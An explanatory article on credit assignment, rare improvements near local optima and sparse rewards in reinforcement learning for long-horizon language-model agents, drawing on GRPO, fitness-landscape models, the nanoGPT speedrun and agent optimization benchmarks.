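# Credit assignment and rare improvements near local optima in long-horizon reinforcement learning

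## What do credit, sparse reward and local optimum mean here?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes actions, its surroundings respond, and it occasionally receives a number called the reward, which measures how well it is doing. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. Researchers long applied the method mainly to games, robots and control problems. In the 2020s they began applying it to large language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) divides that work into phases: training on human ratings of short replies, then training on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and now training agents. An agent here is a language model that browses websites, calls tools or repairs software over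 many rounds before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded.

Two difficulties get worse as agents improve and their tasks lengthen. An agent that is already good at a task seldom beats its best result because it has already learned the easy improvements, and it learns little from attempts that only match that result. When a reward arrives only once, after hundreds of decisions, the agent also can't tell from the reward alone which decisions earned it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions led to a result. Either difficulty can occur without the other, but an agent doing long tasks near the limit of its ability usually faces both.

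### An agent that speeds up a program

Suppose an agent's task is to make a program run faster. The best version so far runs in 2,000 microseconds. The agent reads the code, changes a few lines, runs the tests, looks at the timings and changes something else. After 40 rounds it stops. A script then checks that the final program still gives correct answers and measures how long it takes, and only this final check counts towards the score.

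An agent's policy is the rule that chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. Here the policy is the language model, and the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, determine the probability of each possible action. An attempt is one complete run, from the first look at the code to the final timing. In the literature, an attempt is also called a trajectory, rollout or episode. The horizon is the number of actions in an attempt.

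The length of a horizon depends on what counts as one action, which for a language model can be a token or a turn. A token is a word or fragment of a word, and the model chooses each one it writes. A turn is a whole message, usually ending in a command or an edit, and the outside world responds only when the turn is finished. According to Zhang, a model solving a hard competition problem may write 10,000 to 30,000 tokens in a single turn, while agents typically take between 10 and 100 turns or more. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software bugs, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. At that rate, the 40-turn attempt above would use roughly 80,000 tokens.

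Tokens also differ from turns in that a token only adds to the existing text. A turn is followed by a response from outside the model, such as compiler output, test results or a web page, which can vary from run to run or omit information the agent needs.

The outcome reward is the score at the end. In its simplest form, it is 1 if the final program is correct and runs in under 2,000 microseconds, and 0 otherwise. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, assumes this kind of yes-or-no reward. A finer score could increase with every microsecond saved. With either reward, the improvement rate p is the probability that an attempt beats the best solution so far.

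### From a score to a change in the policy

A raw score is of little use for learning without something to compare it with. If an attempt earns a reward of 1 for beating 2,000 microseconds and 0 otherwise, and one attempt in twenty succeeds, the expected reward before an attempt starts is 0.05. This expected reward is the baseline. The advantage is how much better an attempt or an action did than the baseline, so a success here has an advantage of 0.95 and a failure one of −0.05. Because failure was the likely outcome, each failure changes the policy only slightly, while each success changes it much more.

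The policy-gradient rule turns advantages into learning. In words: make each action more probable in proportion to its advantage, and less probable if the advantage is negative. As a formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward that the policy earns, and T for the horizon. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$, which is everything in the attempt up to that point. Nudging the weights along the gradient of this probability's logarithm makes the action more probable, and the advantage $A_t$ sets the size and sign of the nudge. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the attempts the policy might make, which the algorithm estimates from the attempts it has run. The formula works whether an action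 is a token or a whole turn, since the log-probability of a turn is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

$A_t$ alone determines how credit is assigned. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm described next, illustrates this by writing a family of training methods in nearly this form. Plain imitation of good examples is the case where $A_t$ is always 1.

Subtracting a baseline does not change the sum's average direction, provided the baseline does not depend on the action chosen. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so an equal push on all of them cancels out. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise because, without it, scores between 97 and 103 would push every action up by about 100, obscuring the informative differences of a few points.

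The remaining question is where the baseline comes from. An older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets it from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the final reward from an intermediate state. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for doing without one. The critic is usually about as large as the policy and so takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. The replacement is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and on the running example it works like this:

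1. Sample a group. The policy makes 16 separate attempts at the same task, all starting from the 2,000-microsecond program.
2. Subtract the group mean. The average score of the 16 serves as the baseline. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread.
3. Apply the result to every token. Whatever number an attempt ends up with becomes the advantage of each token the model wrote in it.

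Suppose only one attempt in the group gets below 2,000 microseconds. The mean reward is 1/16, so the winner's advantage is 15/16 and everyone else's is −1/16. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.25, gives 3.75 and −0.25. Every token in the winning attempt gets an advantage of 3.75, whether it belongs to the edit that made the program faster, to a misspelled file name or to a change that the agent undid five turns later.

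GRPO's full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drifting from a reference model, but neither term affects how GRPO assigns credit to individual actions. Group size does affect credit, because GRPO values each attempt only relative to the others in its group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per task than older methods.

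*DeepSeekMath* tested the algorithm on much shorter tasks than a 40-turn job. Its model answered school and competition mathematics questions in a single turn, with 64 answers sampled per question and at most 1,024 tokens per answer. Treating such an answer as a single action is a mild simplification. Developers have since applied the same rule to agents, and *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the recent de facto method for tasks with dozens of local decisions.

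### Local optimum: the program or the policy

A local optimum is a solution that no available small change improves, though a better one may exist further away. The usual analogy is a climber in fog who always walks uphill and stops on the nearest hilltop, which may not be the highest. Marvin Minsky warned in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his 1961 overview of the field, that a "hill-climbing" program, which searches this way, would get trapped on a local peak.

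In the running example, "local optimum" can describe the program. The 2,000-microsecond version is a local optimum if no small edit, such as reordering a loop or resizing a buffer, makes it faster, even though a different algorithm might take only 1,200 microseconds.

"Local optimum" can also describe the policy, which is a point in the space of possible weights. A policy is at a local optimum if no small change in its weights raises its average reward. For example, a policy might spend all 40 turns on small edits and occasionally cut the runtime by a few microseconds. Making it slightly more likely to rewrite the whole algorithm could lower its average reward, because the rewrites it can currently produce are broken. Training would then push it back towards small edits.

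Either condition can occur without the other. A program may have no faster neighbour while the policy still has much to learn, such as how to carry a rewrite through to the end. Or a simple one-line speed-up may exist that the policy almost never writes, so training has few successes, if any, to learn from. Confusing the two conditions leads to the wrong remedy, because a better starting program does not fix the policy, and more training on the same program may not find a better algorithm.

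Whether a program is a local optimum depends on which changes count as small. Even if no single-line edit can speed a program up, 40 turns of coordinated edits may still do so. Minsky pointed out that being able to tell which of two trials is better does not by itself improve on blind search; the searcher also needs some notion of which candidates lie near each other.

Minsky thought flat regions were usually a bigger problem than false peaks. On really hard problems, small changes mostly make no difference and occasionally make a huge one, so the landscape consists of flat tablelands, which Minsky called mesas. A flat stretch is also a local optimum, since nothing nearby is better. How flat the landscape looks depends partly on the scoring. Under the yes-or-no reward above, an attempt that ends at 2,001 microseconds and one that ends with a broken program both score 0.

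### Sparse across attempts, sparse within one

A reward is sparse if it is zero, or the same, for almost all actions or for almost all attempts. These are two separate problems.

Reward is sparse across attempts when few of them earn a score different from the rest. If none of the 16 attempts beats 2,000 microseconds, all score 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The outcomes then contribute nothing to the update, as Zhong and colleagues observe of ties in general, even though the group used more than a million tokens. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remains. The same would happen if all 16 attempts succeeded under a yes-or-no score, because GRPO learns from differences between attempts. A score in microseconds would break most ties, though some of the differences would be timing noise.

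Reward is sparse within an attempt when no single action has a reward of its own. The agent acts for 40 turns and gets one reward. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, says uniform credit then "systematically mis-attributes success and failure" to steps that did not cause them. Zhong and colleagues add that successful attempts frequently contain redundant or flawed actions, and failed ones often contain real diagnostic progress. In the running example, an agent might find the true bottleneck at turn 12 and then break the program at turn 38. GRPO would give both turns the same negative credit.

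When half of all attempts at a 40-turn task succeed, rewards often distinguish good attempts from bad ones, but it is still unclear which turns led to each success. Guessing a four-digit code in one try succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, but the guess clearly deserves the credit. Speeding up a program that is already well tuned is hard in both ways, because improvements are rare and it is difficult to tell which actions produced them.

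### What credit is, and where the problem comes from

In ordinary terms, credit is an action's share in bringing about a result, but this has proved hard to define mathematically. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) define the problem as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They find that the field has many measures of influence but little discussion of what credit is. In their toy example, the agent chooses between two actions at every step, but only the first choice determines whether it reaches the reward. The later actions also come before the reward but have no effect on whether the agent reaches it.

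Even a single turn can be hard to score with one number. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent told to remove a song from every playlist. It deletes the song from one playlist but overlooks another where it had already seen the song. In that turn, the agent makes progress but fails to use information it had.

Credit here means credit over time, or temporal credit. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish it from structural credit assignment, the problem of determining which network weights are responsible for an outcome. In the policy-gradient formula, the gradient assigns credit to the weights, and the advantage has to assign it over time.

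Minsky named the credit assignment problem, asking how a learning machine that wins a game of chess or writes a working computer program should divide the credit among the many decisions involved. Minsky wrote that giving each of a million decisions one-millionth of the credit would work only in machines whose decisions were largely independent, and that such machines were correspondingly weak problem-solvers. *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, made assigning credit over time a research subject in its own right.

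Minsky's example of what goes wrong is similar to the running example. R. M. Friedberg built a machine that tried to write 64-instruction programs for very simple tasks, such as combining two bits. Whenever a program worked, the machine raised the chance that each of its instructions would appear again in the same position. It solved some of the tasks, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this partly to the mesas, since changing one instruction at a time was too small a step, and partly to credit. A program works because its instructions act together as a group, so rewarding them one by one reinforced the wrong thing.

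## Why do improvements become rarer near a local optimum?

Friedberg's machine had trouble finding any program that worked. An agent that already has a good program may find many others that work, but few will beat the one it has, and the better its program gets, the fewer will. Three simple models of search quantify this, though they differ on how fast the improvement rate p falls, and even on whether it has to fall. Biologists devised two of them, since evolution also searches by trying changes and keeping the ones that help.

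### Independent attempts

Suppose the agent from the running example makes repeated attempts, always restarting from the 2,000-microsecond program and learning nothing in between. Its scores are then independent draws from a single distribution. After n attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the latest is the best with probability 1/n. The hundredth attempt sets a new best with probability 1%, and the ten-thousandth with probability 0.01%. This holds for any distribution in which attempts never tie.

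The expected number of new bests in n attempts, counting the first attempt, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or roughly ln n + 0.58. A thousand attempts yield about 7.5 new bests and a million yield about 14.4, so the last 999,000 attempts add only about seven. The wait for the next new best grows with the number of attempts already made. The chance that the best of the first n attempts is still the best at attempt m is n/m, so the search has only an even chance of improving by the time it has doubled its attempts. The average wait is infinite, because a lucky early attempt can remain the best for an extremely long time.

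Consider GRPO with groups of 16 attempts, where only a new best is rewarded. If the policy has not improved, the chance that a group contains at least one new best is 16/(n + 16), where n is the number of earlier attempts. That chance is 50% for the second group, 9% after 160 attempts, and 1% after 1,600.

### Walking uphill on a random landscape

Most searches build on their last success. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) analyses one such search, with evolving DNA and proteins in mind. Each solution has a score and D neighbours, which are the solutions one allowed change away. In the baseline version of the model the scores are random, so a neighbour of an excellent solution is no likelier to be good than any other solution. This is called an uncorrelated landscape. The search tries neighbours in random order, moves to the first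 one that scores higher, and repeats. This route, called an adaptive walk, ends at a local optimum, where no neighbour scores higher.

Suppose 500 of the current program's 1,000 neighbours are faster, so the search needs two tries on average to find one. The program it finds could be anywhere in the upper half of the ranking, so on average it ranks halfway between the old program and the best possible one. Only a quarter of all programs are then faster, including about 250 of its own 1,000 neighbours, so the next improvement takes four tries on average. By this estimate, each success halves the share of faster neighbours and doubles the expected number of tries.

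| Improvements so far | Faster neighbours out of 1,000 | Expected tries for the next improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2 |
| 1 | 250 | 4 |
| 3 | 62 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 64 |
| 7 | 4 | 256 |
| 9 | 1 | about 1,000 |

The first nine improvements take 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 512 = 1,022 tries, and the ninth alone takes about half of them.

Kauffman and Levin estimated that a walk takes at most log₂(D − 1) steps on average, even from the worst possible start, which is about 10 steps for 1,000 neighbours. They assumed that each step lands exactly on its average position and argued that this overstates the length, which later results confirm. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) gives the average length on a large random landscape as the natural logarithm of the number of neighbours, which is 6.9 steps for 1,000.

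Each success multiplies the share of better solutions by a random number between 0 and 1. That number averages 1/2, but over many successes the natural logarithms of these numbers add up, and they average −1. A typical success therefore divides the share by e, about 2.7, so p falls somewhat faster than the table suggests.

Kauffman and Levin compared their estimate with antibodies, which mutate during an infection until they bind their target well. The gene region involved has about 1,000 single-letter neighbours, and biologists had typically counted six to eight changes. The corrected estimate of 6.9 fits that range better than their own estimate of 10. Kauffman and Levin urged caution because researchers rarely had the intermediate mutants and some had counted up to 30 changes.

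How many improvements a search makes depends on how it picks them. A greedy walk, which tests every neighbour and moves to the best, averages 1.7 steps, however many neighbours there are. A "reluctant" walk always takes the smallest improvement available, and in Nowak and Krug's simulations it lasts about half as many steps as there are neighbours. The greedy walk still ends higher on average, so a long run of improvements is poor evidence that a search has got far.

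Kauffman and Levin also considered long jumps, which change so much at once that the new solution's score is unrelated to the old one's. Local optima then disappear, because the search can reach any solution from any other, but improvements still become rarer. By their estimate, the wait again doubles after each success, so a search makes about log₂ G improvements in G rounds, or about ten in a thousand rounds. They noted the similarity to the theory of records, and the process is the independent-attempts model again, whose exact count grows as ln G, or 0.69 log₂ G. When they simulated the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, the count grew as 0.8 log₂ G for 100 cities, with a spread of 0.6 to 1.2 that includes both 0.69 and their estimate of 1.

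Long jumps also yield smaller gains in larger systems. In one set of simulated gene networks, an unselected network scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. After a hundred rounds of rewiring half the connections, scores reached 0.88 with 20 genes, 0.77 with 50 and 0.67 with 100.

### Fisher's model: step size and distance

Improvements become rarer near an optimum even on a smooth landscape with a single peak, where a search cannot get trapped on a false peak. The biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher described such a landscape in 1930. In his model, a solution is a point in n dimensions, and its score depends only on its distance d from the optimum. A change is a step of length r in a random direction.

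To see why, let c be the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the optimum, so that c = 1 means heading straight for it and c = 0 means moving sideways. After the step, the squared distance to the optimum is d² + r² − 2drc. That is smaller than d² only if c is greater than r/2d. A step that leans slightly towards the optimum is not enough, because it also drifts sideways, and the drift matters more the closer the optimum is. In many dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any particular one: c is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that a step helps is therefore

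$$P \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2d}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 100 and r = 0.1, about 31% of steps help at distance 1, 16% at distance 0.5 and 2.3% at distance 0.25. Once the optimum is closer than half a step, no step of that length can help.

*Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) recounts Fisher's result that a random mutation is always more likely to be harmful than helpful, though the odds approach even as the mutation gets smaller. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (2016) puts the step length needed for a reasonable chance of improvement at about d/√n, where d is the distance to the optimum and n is the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a step should therefore cover roughly a tenth of the remaining distance.

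A search can therefore keep succeeding if it shortens its steps as it goes. In the 1970s, Ingo Rechenberg, a pioneer of evolutionary computing, proposed the one-fifth success rule, which lengthens the steps when more than a fifth of recent tries succeed and shortens them when fewer do. Tiny steps succeed nearly half the time but gain almost nothing, while large steps gain more when they succeed but seldom do. In Fisher's smooth landscape, expected progress per try is greatest when about 27% of tries succeed. The next table compares a search that keeps its step at 0.1 with one that always uses the best step length, both in 100 dimensions.

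| Distance to optimum | Share of steps that help, step fixed at 0.1 | Best step length | Share that help | Average reduction in distance when a step helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.12 | 27% | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.061 | 27% | 0.0037 |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.031 | 27% | 0.0019 |
| 0.125 | under 0.01% | 0.015 | 27% | 0.0009 |

With the steps resized, each halving of the distance takes about 340 tries, so the search never stalls. But after each halving, a typical success moves the search half as far, and the gain in score shrinks even more, because near a smooth peak the shortfall in score is usually proportional to the square of the distance. Suppose a program at distance 1 runs 100 microseconds slower than the best possible one. A typical success there saves about 1.5 microseconds. At distance 0.25, the program is about 6 microseconds slower than the best possible one, and a typical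 success saves about 0.09. More than a quarter of the changes still help, but if the timer varies by a microsecond from run to run, the script can't identify them, and a yes-or-no reward for beating the best time would mostly reward lucky timings.

### Where the models stop applying

Random landscapes have more local optima than real ones. Two programs that differ by one line usually run at similar speeds, so the real landscape is correlated. By Nowak and Krug's numbers, a random landscape over strings of 100 binary letters has roughly 10²⁸ local optima, or about one string in 101. If each letter's contribution to the score depends only on itself and the next letter, their growth formula gives on the order of 100,000. With fewer local optima to stop at, walks last longer, as *Adaptive walks and distribution of beneficial fitness effects* (2013) also reports.

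Correlation might even delay the decline. Kauffman and Levin analysed a landscape where a solution and its neighbours always lie within a limited band of the ranking. Almost half the neighbours then stay better for most of the climb, and the halving starts only inside the top band. A search on such a landscape would seem to be going well until shortly before it stalled. In their simulated gene networks and travelling-salesman tours, however, improvements slowed throughout the climb, and in the middle of it the number of improvements again grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kauffman and Levin could not explain why two such different problems agreed.

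Whether a solution is a local optimum depends on which moves are allowed, and allowing larger moves removes many local optima. A random landscape over strings of 20 binary letters has about 50,000 local optima if a move changes one letter, but about 5,000 if a move can change one or two, because most of the original optima have a better string two letters away. However, each string then has 210 neighbours instead of 20. In the travelling salesman simulations, a search that swapped one pair of cities at a time stalled after about 60 improvements. Searches that made two or three swaps at once kept improving, but improvements came more slowly with four swaps than with three.

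Some landscapes have local optima that a search cannot reach in a reasonable time. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) showed that on some landscapes, from some starting points, every uphill path to a local optimum is exponentially long. If, as computer scientists widely assume, some problems of finding a local optimum have no efficient algorithm, then no evolutionary process can reach a peak efficiently on every landscape, even when each gene interacts with only two others. A search on such a landscape can keep finding improvements for any practical length of time. Its rate of progress therefore does not prove that it is near a local optimum or that it will ever reach one.

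The models also treat changes as random, whereas a language model reads the code and the earlier results before it edits. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the earlier results matter. They stopped seven frontier models about halfway through long optimization tasks and continued each in two copies. One copy kept everything it had learned, while the other received only the current solution, with all notes and code comments removed. The copy with its memory usually produced a better next version. For six of the models, its average advantage ranged from 0.04 (Claude Opus 4.7) to 0.15 (LongCat-2.0) on a scale from 0 to 1. The exception was Kimi-K2.7-Code, which did slightly worse with its memory. Retained notes helped the agents avoid known dead ends, which a random mutation can't do. In fewer cases, the notes carried forward a wrong conclusion or tied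 the agent to a local optimum.

An informed searcher probably tries its most promising ideas first. This speeds up early progress but is also another reason for p to fall, because the remaining ideas are ones the model thought less promising or never considered. These may lie outside its habits. Li and colleagues examined the best of three solutions for each model and task, and only three of these 252 solutions used a method that clearly went beyond established techniques. If a model keeps to its habits, its repeated attempts are far from independent, and the 1/n rule may overestimate the chance of improvement.

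### The nanoGPT speedrun

The longest publicly documented search of this kind is the nanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Each record is set by a new version of the training program, and anyone may build on the last one. The speedrun is the running example on a larger scale, with people doing most of the searching.

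Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces the project's dated table of records for the first year. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, analysed the history up to March 2026, by which time 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Together, the two sources divide the history into three stretches, and the average cuts are calculated from their figures.

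| Period | New records | Training time in minutes | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 45 to 2.93 | 13% |
| February to May 2025 | 2 | 3.01 to 2.98 | 0.6% |
| June 2025 to March 2026 | 54 | 2.98 to 1.43 | 1.4% |

(The organizers changed the timing rules after January 2025, which is why the second row starts slightly above the end of the first.)

After the 22nd record, on 24 May 2025, records came faster than ever, about five a month, though each was worth around a tenth as much as the early ones. The 22nd had saved 1.4 seconds and had come 118 days after the 21st, on 26 January, so a reader that spring could fairly have concluded that the program was near a local optimum. Successes stayed frequent while their size fell, which resembles Fisher's landscape with shrinking steps more than the random landscape. The number of records also rules out the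 simplest model, in which contributors make independent attempts, because setting 77 records would then have taken about 10³³ attempts.

The time between records is a poor measure of effort, though. The longest gap in Trendshift's table is the 120 days from June to October 2024, when the program was still slow and easy to improve but few people were competing. The pause of early 2025 was shorter. METR also points out that the history shows only the ideas that worked. Nobody knows how many attempts failed between records, so the speedrun shows progress over time, but we can't use it to estimate p.

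METR classified the records and found that shallow and moderately difficult changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, supplied about 21-fold of the total 31-fold speed-up. The first 20 records mostly took ideas from published research and included only one invention, Muon, an improved rule for updating a network's weights. A third of the later records were original, but all the invented ideas together gave only a 1.6-fold speed-up, compared with 6.7-fold for ideas imported unchanged. The contributors seem to have used up the ready-made improvements first and then had to invent. But difficulty did not rise smoothly, since Muon was the third record and two of the most original ideas were numbers 58 and 62.

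### Agents on the same problem

AI agents have since worked on the speedrun. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, one built on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.7, that made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. They worked on a separate track where the aim is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible and only the optimizer and related settings may change. Claude's best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. Prime Intellect published the agents' best result over time and the logs of the failed runs.

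In one session, Claude wrote "every marginal lever exhausted" in its log and repeatedly stopped to wait for instructions. Its best recipe then took around 3,100 steps. Later sessions cut this to 3,040 and then 2,930, largely by using optimizer variants that people had published in the meantime. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. A thorough round of removals and retuning saved about 20 steps because some components had been harmful, so the recipe had been at a local optimum only with respect to additions.

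Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* extends the comparison to 153 runs by 18 models and lists each model's best result after 24 hours and at the end. Its percentages imply a starting point of 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 cut 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the next seven to eight days, or about 37 a day. Sonnet 5 cut 170 steps on the first day and 15 on the second. Opus 4.8 slowed much less, from 110 steps to about 80 a day. These are each model's best runs, so they overstate what a typical run achieves. They fit the expectation of falling returns, but about half of Fable 5's total gain came after it slowed.

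### Seven models on 36 tasks

Most benchmarks report only a final score, but Li and colleagues also tracked the best score so far at each checkpoint. Their 36 tasks cover model training, system optimization, puzzles and code for graphics processors. Each task starts from a correct but deliberately slow or weak solution, and a script scores the result on a scale set by that solution and an expert's. Seven models ran each task three times, for 756 runs in total, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours.

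Opus 4.7 averaged nearly 12 checkpoints per run and had, on average, 53% of its eventual best score by the first. GPT-5.5 had 45% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Gains therefore arrive early, as the theoretical models predict, but Gemini's figure is high mainly because it did little afterwards, averaging only 2.5 checkpoints. Opus closed 53% of the gap that remained after its first checkpoint, and Gemini closed 17%. A score can stop rising because improvements have run out or because the agent has stopped looking for them.

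*AutoLab* (2026), which introduced the 36 tasks, points to the same distinction. Across 17 models, the best predictor of success was persistence in measuring, editing and trying again, rather than the quality of the first attempt. Most models either quit early or used up their budgets with little progress.

There is also evidence against early plateaus. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) ran 15 frontier models on 77 long command-line tasks and found that many runs kept improving throughout. Scores for partial progress often rose steadily even in runs that never passed. This does not contradict the speedrun result, because those scores measure progress towards finishing a task. An unfinished task has many obvious next steps, but there may be none left for a finished program that already runs fast.

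### One success in fifteen

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) set a harder test. They took five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 machine-learning conferences, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked an agent built on GPT-5 to beat the older methods that remained. Those methods were strong, so the agent started close to the best that people had achieved. It made three runs at each paper, with 12 hours and a $10 budget per run.

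It beat the strongest older method in 1 of 15 runs. That run was 11.5% ahead on the average of the task's two measures. It beat even the withheld method on one measure, 0.589 to 0.463, but scored below the older method on the other. Garikaparthi and colleagues also plotted scores against time, and found that most gains came early and scores levelled off after about nine hours. When they gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, most of the extra time went on retries and the results did not improve.

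This looks like a search stuck at a local optimum, and part of the evidence supports this, since the agent's ideas hardly varied. In more than 20 runs on one task, every method combined the same two ingredients under a different name. On the other tasks, the agent also settled on one approach early, often one suggested by the code it was given, and then made small variations on it.

In a separate experiment, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of the withheld method, but it still did not beat the older methods. On one task it reached an accuracy of 78.5%, compared with 86.8% for the older method, and on another a bug kept the new component from producing any data. They concluded that carrying out an idea limited the agent more than finding one. If so, changes to the code could have produced better solutions, but the policy couldn't make those changes successfully.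 Counting failed runs can't distinguish this from a case where no change to the code would help. The result is also specific to GPT-5, an earlier model than those later used on the speedrun.

### Plateaus that ended

The early-2025 pause in the NanoGPT speedrun is the best-documented plateau that turned out to be temporary. It ended when a new person arrived with different things to try. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, written by the contributor behind most of the gains, lists 16 separate changes, none of which saved more than four seconds of a three-minute run by the contributor's rough estimates. The contributor had been studying language models for about six months, in spare time, and advises against applying methods from published papers because competitors have already read them. A commenter on the post had thought the competition was saturated after a 15-fold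 improvement in eight months.

Clear examples of large jumps after a stall are harder to find. Muon cut the record time by 21% after 120 days without a record, but there was so little activity beforehand that the gap hardly counts as a failed search. Six weeks later, a new way of computing the network's attention step cut the time by 30%, but the previous record was only nine days old.

The clearest case comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues prompted the agent, after every five new versions, to check whether progress had levelled off and, if so, to try a larger structural change. On a task about routing requests between tools, the agent had been refining its Python code at a score of about 0.37. After the prompt, it rewrote the program in C, a much faster language, and the score rose to about 0.68. The earlier score may well have been a local optimum for an agent making small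 edits to Python, even though a single rewrite nearly doubled it. This is only one case, and a rewrite could as easily have failed.

Jumps like this make it hard to estimate how far a search still has to go. In a July post on measuring the value of agents' optimization work, METR (2026) says that its method suits problems with fairly smooth returns to effort and that lumpy returns are harder to measure for both people and agents. METR also expects agents to make less progress on problems that other agents have already optimized.

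## What does a learning algorithm receive when few attempts improve?

Once a program runs in 2,000 microseconds, most attempts to speed it up fail. The transcripts of those attempts may contain a lot of detail, but GRPO learns from a single reward per attempt. Those rewards depend on the improvement rate p and on the rule that converts runtime into reward.

### Three rewards for the same attempts

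Suppose that in one group of 16 attempts, one ends at 1,900 microseconds and one at 1,990. Nine leave the speed unchanged, two slow the program to 2,400 and three break it. A developer could reward these attempts in at least three ways:

- Pass or fail: 1 for a correct program that beats 2,000 microseconds, and 0 for anything else.
- Raw score: the program's speed relative to the current best, which is 2,000 divided by the runtime. A broken program scores 0.
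- Gain over the best: the number of microseconds saved, and 0 if none.

The table gives the resulting GRPO advantages.

| Result | Attempts | Pass or fail | Raw score | Gain over the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 microseconds | 1 | 2.56 | 0.65 | 3.73 |
| 1,990 microseconds | 1 | 2.56 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 microseconds | 9 | −0.37 | 0.51 | −0.28 |
| 2,400 microseconds | 2 | −0.37 | 0.10 | −0.28 |
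| Broken program | 3 | −0.37 | −1.99 | −0.28 |

Under the raw score, changing nothing earns 0.51 and a 5% improvement earns 0.65. The difference between 1,900 and 2,000 microseconds is tiny compared with that between a working program and a broken one, so this group mainly trains the agent not to break things. This is useful early in training, but later it favours a cautious policy that edits little.

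A pass-or-fail reward separates improvements from other attempts, but it gives the same reward for saving 10 microseconds as for saving 100, and the same reward to an unchanged program as to a broken one. Rewarding the size of the gain gives nearly all the credit to the best attempt. If only one attempt improves, however, both rewards give that attempt an advantage of 3.75 and each of the others −0.25, whether it saved 100 microseconds or 0.1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

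Developers who train models to write fast code for graphics processors have mostly adapted the raw score. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, found that rewarding the speed-up itself let outliers and easy programs dominate. They switched to four fixed reward levels: −1 for a wrong program, 1 for a correct one, and 2 or 3 for beating one or both of two standard versions by more than 5%. They report that this worked significantly better. But the margin filters out small gains. In the running example, it would not count the 1,900-microsecond program as an improvement, because that program is exactly 5% faster.

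Other systems compress the score. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) uses the logarithm of the speed-up because doubling the speed of a well-tuned program is arguably harder than speeding up an untuned one 50-fold. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for code that compiles, 1.0 for correct results, and up to 1.5 for speed, in proportion to the square of the logarithm of the speed-up. Doubling the speed earns 0.375, whereas going from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds earns 0.002. This reward suits a model that still struggles to write correct code, but near a local optimum it practically rewards only correctness.

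On one such program, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) compared ordinary training on the average reward with no training. The trained model's best runtime was 5,329 microseconds, and the best of 25,600 attempts without training took 5,352. The best human version took 1,371. The paper's full method reached 1,203, but it also builds on earlier solutions and uses an objective that favours the best attempts, so the reward definition can't explain the whole difference.

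### Groups in which every reward is equal

Pass or fail and the gain share a weakness: the group ties when no attempt beats the current best, and GRPO then learns nothing from the outcomes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, this happens with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. At 80,000 tokens per attempt, the cost of obtaining one group with any success in it rises quickly:

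| Improvement rate p | Groups with no success | Attempts per group with a success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 20 | 1.6 million |
| 0.01 | 85% | 108 | 8.6 million |
| 0.001 | 98% | 1,008 | 81 million |

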